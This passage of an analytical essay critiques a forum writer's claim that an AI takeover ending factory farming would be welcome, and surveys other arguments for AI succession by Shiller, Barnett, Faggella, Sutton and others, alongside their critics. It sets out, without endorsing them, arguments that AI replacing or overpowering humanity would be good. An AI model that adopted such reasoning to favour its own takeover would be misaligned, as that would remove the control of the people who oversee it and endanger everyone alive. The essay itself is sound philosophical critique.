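The AI world without farms has the least total suffering, the present world has more and the crowded world has the most. The order is reversed if the worlds are ranked by how much their worst-off individual suffers. Someone who adds up suffering across individuals would welcome the AI that closes the farms. Ball, who judges by the worst-off individual, would have to oppose it, although it relieves nearly everyone, because one mind would suffer slightly more than anyone does now. He would also have to welcome the crowded world, because nobody there is in agony, even though a thousand beings live in considerable pain.

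The numbers also make the choice look easier than it would be. Ball admits that we cannot know who is suffering worst and that there is no obvious way to rank suffering. Daoust doubts that a scale from 1 to 10 works at all, since different degrees of suffering also differ in kind. In practice, nobody could tell a mind at 10.1 from one at 9.9, yet Ball's verdict on the farmless world would depend on that difference.

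Two months after the Forum post, Ball argued in *Robots Won't Be Conscious* (2022) that AI systems will not have feelings. Feelings evolved, he argued, to push animals with limited information toward food and away from danger. He thought AI systems will have far more information and will only need to convince people that they have feelings. If he is right, AI systems will not suffer, though humans or animals in their power still could.

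But he did not rule out conscious machines. In *What Is Consciousness?* (2025), he says he highly doubts that consciousness depends on a particular material, although he thinks a silicon neural network is not enough by itself. He also thinks the most complex conscious creatures have more intense experiences than the simplest. If that pattern continues beyond humans, a conscious AI more complex than we are might suffer more than any person can.

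### The worst moment of a takeover

Ball's ethics can support the postscript, then, only if an AI victory would reduce the worst suffering that anyone undergoes. Ending animal farming might not do that. He says that farms keep animals in a state worse than death, but his view of complex minds suggests that the worst-off individual is more likely to be a human in extreme pain than a chicken. It might also be a wild animal. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Wild Animal Initiative* (2025) notes that many wild animals die painfully of disease, hunger or predation, and an AI that only closed the farms would not prevent those deaths. Ball once told another forum user that he would rather be a wild animal than a factory-farmed chicken, but he was comparing typical lives, and his ethics give priority to the worst one.

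The suffering caused by the takeover itself also counts. If AI killed or enslaved eight billion people, some of them would probably suffer about as badly as a human can. Suppose there is a maximum that one person can suffer, as Lewis thought. If humanity carries on as before, some people will probably reach it through illness or torture. The worst suffering would then be equally bad with or without a takeover, and Ball's test would give a tie. The natural argument for breaking the tie in favour of AI is that far fewer beings would reach the maximum after a takeover, but that requires counting them.

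Some takeovers would pass the test. An AI that quickly and painlessly killed every sentient being would end the worst suffering, and one that took control gently and abolished severe pain would reduce it without killing anyone. Ball gives no reason to think either kind of takeover is likely.

### Cluelessness and confidence

Even if Ball settled what "better" means, he would still have to explain how he knows that an AI victory would probably be better. He argues in the main essay that nobody can know whether work aimed at the far future does more good than harm, but in the postscript he says that humanity's defeat would likely be an improvement. If so, successful work to prevent a takeover would probably do more harm than good, which is a judgment he says nobody can make.

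His example of sign uncertainty shows the same conflict. He warned that American caution might let a totalitarian AI from China arrive first. He later thanked Karnofsky on the forum for making a similar point, that one group's caution could let a reckless group win, and wished it got more consideration. But someone who welcomes an AI victory has less reason to fear reckless developers. Ball could reply that an AI serving a dictatorship would leave humans in power and the farms open, which would be worse than an AI that defeats everyone, though he does not say this.

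The best defence of Ball's confidence starts from the known harm in the present. He told the same forum user that he could hardly imagine supporting the torture of farmed chickens for some theoretical benefit. That harm is a good reason to close farms, but a poor basis for predicting what would replace humanity, because it is evidence about only one of the two worlds he is comparing. If the present were about as bad as a world can be, almost any change would be an improvement. Ball may believe the present is that bad, but he has not shown it, and a mind at 10.1 would be a counterexample.

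A defender could add that Ball is judging an outcome and recommending no action, while sign uncertainty is about actions. This distinction is real and helped him with the question about viruses, but it helps less here because judging the outcome and judging the action require much of the same information. People do not know whether slowing AI would do good partly because they do not know what an AI-run world would be like.

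Finally, Ball admits, to his credit, that he may be wrong. But "likely" still means better than even odds, and he offers no evidence about an AI's goals to support that estimate. He can reasonably say that the present is bad enough that nobody should assume what replaces it would be worse, but "probably a huge improvement" is a much larger claim.

### Is the post advice?

The title says readers should welcome the robots too, which sounds like a recommendation. Ball's later posts make it hard to read as a plan of action. He is still critical of the longtermists' priorities, though. In *Why I'm not an EA, short updated version* (2025), he objects that people in EA put human survival first without question. He also says that people who work on the far future can never fail, because they have no way to measure their results.

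In December 2025, Ball posted a mock guide for people who think they are smarter than everyone around them. In it, he tells them to ignore pigs on factory farms and cancer patients dying without strong painkillers, and to work instead on "something you will have no impact on, like AI or future robots". He had warned readers that the piece would be satirical, so its wording may be exaggerated. But the joke works only if he thinks such work is futile.

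If readers have no impact on AI, they can neither hasten nor prevent a takeover, and can change only how they feel about it. Ball's example about China also fails, because people with no impact on AI cannot give anyone the lead. Perhaps he changed his mind after 2022, or perhaps he meant "no impact that you could ever check", which would fit both his earlier cluelessness and his complaint about measurement.

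Ball's practical advice has been more consistent. In 2023, he wrote that we should focus on individuals who exist, who are suffering the most and whom we can help. Taken literally, the first condition would exclude most of his own charity's work. Chickens raised for meat usually live a few weeks, so a person who gives up chicken today mostly spares birds that have not hatched. He presumably means beings whose suffering we can be nearly sure of, which includes next year's chickens but not the inhabitants of an AI-run world. By that standard, his readers should spend their time helping chickens, whether or not they would welcome an AI takeover.

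## How does Ball's view differ from other cases for AI succession?

Ball welcomes AI because it might stop humans from doing harm. Most other people who would accept AI as humanity's successor base their hopes on the AI itself, usually that its minds will have better lives than ours. Both positions count as successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named the view, according to *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a critical post from the blog No Set Gauge.

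The blogger distinguishes control successionism, in which AI rather than people steers the future, from experiential successionism, in which AIs also replace humans and animals as the beings whose experiences make the world matter. Ball's argument requires only the change of control. He writes in his essay that nobody could ever know for sure whether robots are sentient, so the postscript does not depend on their happiness. It would work just as well if animals were the only sentient beings left, provided they suffered less.

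### AI minds that matter in themselves

The philosopher Derek Shiller made one of the most direct cases for succession in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, but without our cruelty, irrational desires and ageing. Such creatures could have much better lives than we do. The land, energy and materials that now support humans could support them instead, so Shiller concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave them the resources.

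Shiller's argument relies on the principle that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations if this requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us, even if doing so changes who those generations will be. In support, he points out that most people think it would be wrong to heat the planet for our own small gain, even though the people who suffered from the heat would owe their existence to our choice. If we may not make the future much worse for a small benefit, he sees no good reason why we may refuse a small sacrifice that would make it much better.

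Shiller rules out force and suicide, and imagines people having fewer children, or artificial ones instead, until the last humans live among their AI successors. Many people would find it a great loss to have no children, or to know that nobody ever will again. If that loss is great enough, the principle no longer applies. Shiller leaves open whether replacement is a duty, and says a right to reproductive autonomy may allow people to decline.

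Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who posts on the same forum as Ball, asks in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) what would be lost if alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals and values its makers intend) failed. A total utilitarian does not care whose preferences the future satisfies, so alignment would matter much more to them if it made future minds more likely to be conscious. Barnett doubts that it would. Consciousness seems to have arisen separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He infers that consciousness is probably not rare, and that even an AI obsessed with paperclips might enjoy making them, as people enjoy luxury watches.

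The octopus is only modest evidence about AI, since octopuses and humans both have nervous systems that evolved to keep a body alive. Barnett's argument is stronger where he compares AIs with actual humans rather than ideal ones. He notes that few people are total utilitarians, and that people's most common motive for creating other conscious beings seems to be to use them, for example as meat. He comes closest to Ball in a separate post, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, where he says he has little faith in human kindness relative to that of a default unaligned AI.

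But Barnett does not welcome humanity's defeat. He thinks extinction would be very bad, mainly because it would kill everyone alive at the time, and he thinks alignment is worth pursuing for their sake. He opposes a long delay in developing AI. Some people, he says, would postpone a cure for ageing by 100 years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that cut would save 80 million lives in expectation, while the delay would leave billions to die of old age. The trade makes sense only to someone who values the species beyond its living members, or who thinks an AI civilisation would be worth much less than a human one.

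Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take over. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium he organised on the idea in New York in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it now, and asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame further if it can.

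Faggella also values what he calls "potentia", which the No Set Gauge blogger thinks is just a new word for something nobody has managed to define. Common candidates for the ultimate good go wrong when maximised. For example, by one standard measure of complexity, the most complex thing possible is random noise. A commenter replied that potentia, as they read Faggella, means life growing more complex while respecting individuals, and is not a quantity to maximise. For the commenter, the real question is what kind of process should shape the future.

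An AI without experiences could not be a worthy successor, whatever potentia is. The astronomer Martin Rees explicitly sets the same condition in *Martin Rees If They're Conscious We Should Step Aside*, an episode of Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory.

### The next stage, or the next generation

Richard Sutton, who in 2025 received the Turing Award, the highest in computer science, thinks succession is inevitable. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He says the successors could be AIs or AI-enhanced humans.

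The argument depends heavily on the lack of a common authority, because succession would not be inevitable if governments could agree to stop and enforce that agreement. Sutton also accepts that an inevitable outcome need not be good, since he says some forms of succession would be bad. He feels positive about succession for a separate reason. He sees the move from living things that copy themselves to minds that design other minds as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life.

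Sutton then gave a reason much closer to Ball's. He said humanity's track record was not very good and the current situation was "pretty bad", so he was open to change. Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s could have said the same about the tsar, but would still have needed to know what kind of change the Bolsheviks would bring before supporting them. This objection applies at least as well to Ball, because he knows very little about what would replace the human rule he criticizes.

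Other people think of AIs as our children. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher and critic of successionism, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Moravec was less alarmed by future machines than many people were because he considered them our progeny and "ourselves in more potent form". The economist Robin Hanson similarly argues that AIs will descend from our culture, and that our biological descendants would also come to hold values we might find strange. One commenter on the No Set Gauge post felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to an AI civilisation of that time.

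The comparison with children assumes that AIs will inherit the right things. In a passage that Barnett quotes, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano writes that it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to the companies we create, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in search of profit. Ball objects to the resemblance itself. It reassures Moravec, but Ball thinks it would make a successor no better than humanity.

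### Extinction without a successor

Ball's reasoning is closer to that of people who want humanity to die out whether or not anything replaces it. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which the American activist Les Knight started in 1991, asks people to stop having children so that the rest of the living world can recover. The philosopher David Benatar, best known for arguing that coming into existence always harms a person, also argues on what he calls misanthropic grounds that people should not create more humans, because humans cause so much suffering and death, much of it to animals.

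This is almost exactly Ball's first premise. But Benatar and Knight want humanity to go extinct only by choice, while Ball welcomes a defeat that people would not have chosen. If people stopped having children, the farms would also close, without the risk of putting an unknown AI in charge, though almost everyone would have to agree to it.

### Two test cases

Ball and most successionists would judge two imaginary futures differently. In one, an AI with no experiences replaces humans and leaves animals in peace. In the other, flourishing, sentient AIs replace humans and keep factory farms running.

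By the reasoning of the postscript, Ball should welcome the AI that leaves animals alone. Knight's movement would like the result but insist on reaching it voluntarily. Shiller, Faggella and Rees would have no reason to want it, because a machine with no life of its own would have replaced humanity. Shiller would probably see a second loss, because many animals would be left in misery. He says in a footnote that it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life as well, since wild animals live "desperate and uncertain lives" and artificial creatures could use the planet better.

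The future with happy AIs and factory farms reverses most of these verdicts. The animals are no worse off than they are today, and the beings in charge have better lives than humans had. Shiller would count that as progress if it came about peacefully, but he would surely rather close the farms and use the land for more AIs. A total utilitarian would agree with him. Faggella's published standard is harder to apply, because someone could argue that no AI that ran such farms would be worthy. Ball would have little reason to be pleased. Human suffering would have ended, but the animals' would continue, and he does not accept that the AIs' joy could make up for it.

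Barnett would regret both futures if they began with the deaths of everyone alive. He could still see value in the AIs. Under preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences rather than pleasant experiences, he could perhaps see value even in those that feel nothing. Sutton's four reasons apply equally to both futures, so they don't favour either. Moravec and Hanson could see the AIs in both futures as heirs, though parents usually hope that their children will be able to enjoy their lives.

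| View | What it values | Must the AI be sentient? | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Less suffering, especially the worst | No | Help those who are suffering now |
| Knight's movement | The recovery of other species | It needs no AI | Have no children |
| Shiller | The best possible lives | Yes | Replace humanity gradually, without force |
| Barnett | The welfare of any mind, and people alive now | Perhaps not, if it has preferences | Pursue alignment but avoid long delays |
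| Faggella | Consciousness and its growth | Yes | Build a worthy successor |
| Sutton | The move to designed intelligence | He does not say | Accept succession and keep it voluntary |
| Moravec and Hanson | The continuation of human culture | They do not make it the test | Treat AIs as descendants |

*The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AI transforms the world at all, it will change it too radically for factory farming to survive. If so, that would remove one objection to Ball's forecast, but the argument would also apply to a future under human control, so it gives no reason to prefer an AI victory.

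### Replacement by force

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander, who had earlier defended AI risk work against Matthews, imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably just as conscious. Alexander thinks nearly everyone would still want humanity to fight back. He doesn't consider this a prejudice, just as it wasn't racist for Native Americans to resist English colonists. He argues that people have rights to life, liberty and property, and that aliens who ignored these rights would be less superior than they thought.

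Shiller can agree with all of this because he forbids force. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary too. Yet when a journalist asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to an extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. That reply is about biology, so it doesn't address Alexander's claim about rights, which a person would have whatever their DNA.

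The objection applies more strongly to Ball than to any of the others, since he responded "Good" to a scenario in which AI might kill or enslave everyone. He could reply that by Alexander's standard, we are less superior than we think, because we treat chickens the way the aliens plan to treat us. That is a fair criticism of the people who run the farms, but it doesn't take away the rights of everyone else, including people who have never eaten meat.

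The philosopher Joe Carlsmith begins a series of essays on power and difference by comparing advanced AI to a second species more powerful than humans. He admits the comparison is far from a proof, but thinks chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He also wants people to be gentle toward AIs that may turn out to matter morally. To show how hard it is to do both, he discusses Timothy Treadwell, who may have been right about the worth of the Alaskan grizzly bears he loved and lived among, but was killed by one of them.

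Hanson regards much of the fear of AI as hostility to beings who are different from us, and some of it may be. But Carlsmith's warning applies to any AIs that are powerful and willing to hurt people, whether or not they are alien or worthless. Humans have reason to fear other humans on the same grounds.

### Which successor, and who decides?

Alexander would be more comfortable with successors that were conscious, existed as separate individuals and cared about art, science and philosophy. He doubts that such AIs will appear by default. Consciousness may occur in only a few kinds of information processing, and an AI that ruthlessly pursued one goal might have no use for music. Barnett is more hopeful because developers train AIs on human writing, so the AIs are likely to absorb human ideas of what is valuable.

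Kulveit thinks that successionists often switch between two claims: that some form of succession might someday be desirable, which is easy to defend, and that whatever succession happens if nobody prevents it will be good, which is much harder to defend. Shiller defends only a version of the first claim. Ball defends the second, because he welcomes the AI that Karnofsky expected by default. He asks less of that AI than Alexander does, but he still needs it to cause less suffering than people do.

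Kulveit also objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice succession would require force or trickery. He thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and that any decision to hand over should wait until then. Carlsmith's idea of a worthy successor, as The Trajectory summarises it, is likewise a wiser civilisation that uses AI as a tool. Against the hope of improving humanity, Shiller argues that our bodies and minds are hard to repair, and that even perfected humans would need far more space and food than artificial creatures. This may be true, but it does not give one generation the authority to decide for all the others.

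The No Set Gauge blogger goes further, saying people may defend their own place in the world without proving that it is best for the universe. A commenter pointed out that AI companies, and eventually AIs, could claim the same right, and that the strongest would win. Ball could add that humans already justify their treatment of animals this way.

Most of Kulveit's post is about why successionism spreads. He argues that people who build AI and know its dangers feel a conflict, and that a story in which replacing humanity is noble or inevitable relieves it. He says such stories can draw on guilt over the treatment of animals, which people can turn into the claim that our replacement would be fair. This describes Ball's theme well but explains little about Ball, who was not building AI and had been campaigning for animals since long before the subject became popular.

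In the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, one reader noted that this kind of explanation could be given for almost any belief, including the belief that AI is dangerous. Another said that it left open whether humans are the best guardians of what matters. Kulveit answered that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had described, and that those who examine the arguments find clear mistakes. His answer is some evidence against Faggella and Sutton, but weaker evidence against Shiller, a philosopher whose more careful version Kulveit does not discuss.

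### The debate in 2026

No one has counted the successionists, but the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks they are few and hold influential positions. Vox calls the view highly influential and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to Faggella's symposium. Those who attended may not have agreed with the view, though a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be okay if humans did not survive. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AIs because they were trained on human writing, which is a new form of Moravec's idea.

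Effective accelerationism, a movement that appeared in 2022, has helped spread the view, according to Vox. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems. He has written that the movement has no particular allegiance to "the biological substrate". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers as his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who heads the startup accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's computer company and added the movement's abbreviation, "e/acc", to his social media profile. But supporting fast development or investing in a computer company doesn't necessarily mean wanting AI to replace humanity.

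Verdon's reason is very different from Ball's because it concerns the growth of intelligence rather than the relief of suffering. The Vox reporter responds to the successionists that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. Ball could agree and add that chickens are valuable to themselves too.

No later successionist or critic appears to cite Ball. Barnett wrote about the value of unaligned AI on the same forum less than two years after Ball's post but did not build on it, and Kulveit described guilt over animals as a source of successionism without mentioning Ball.
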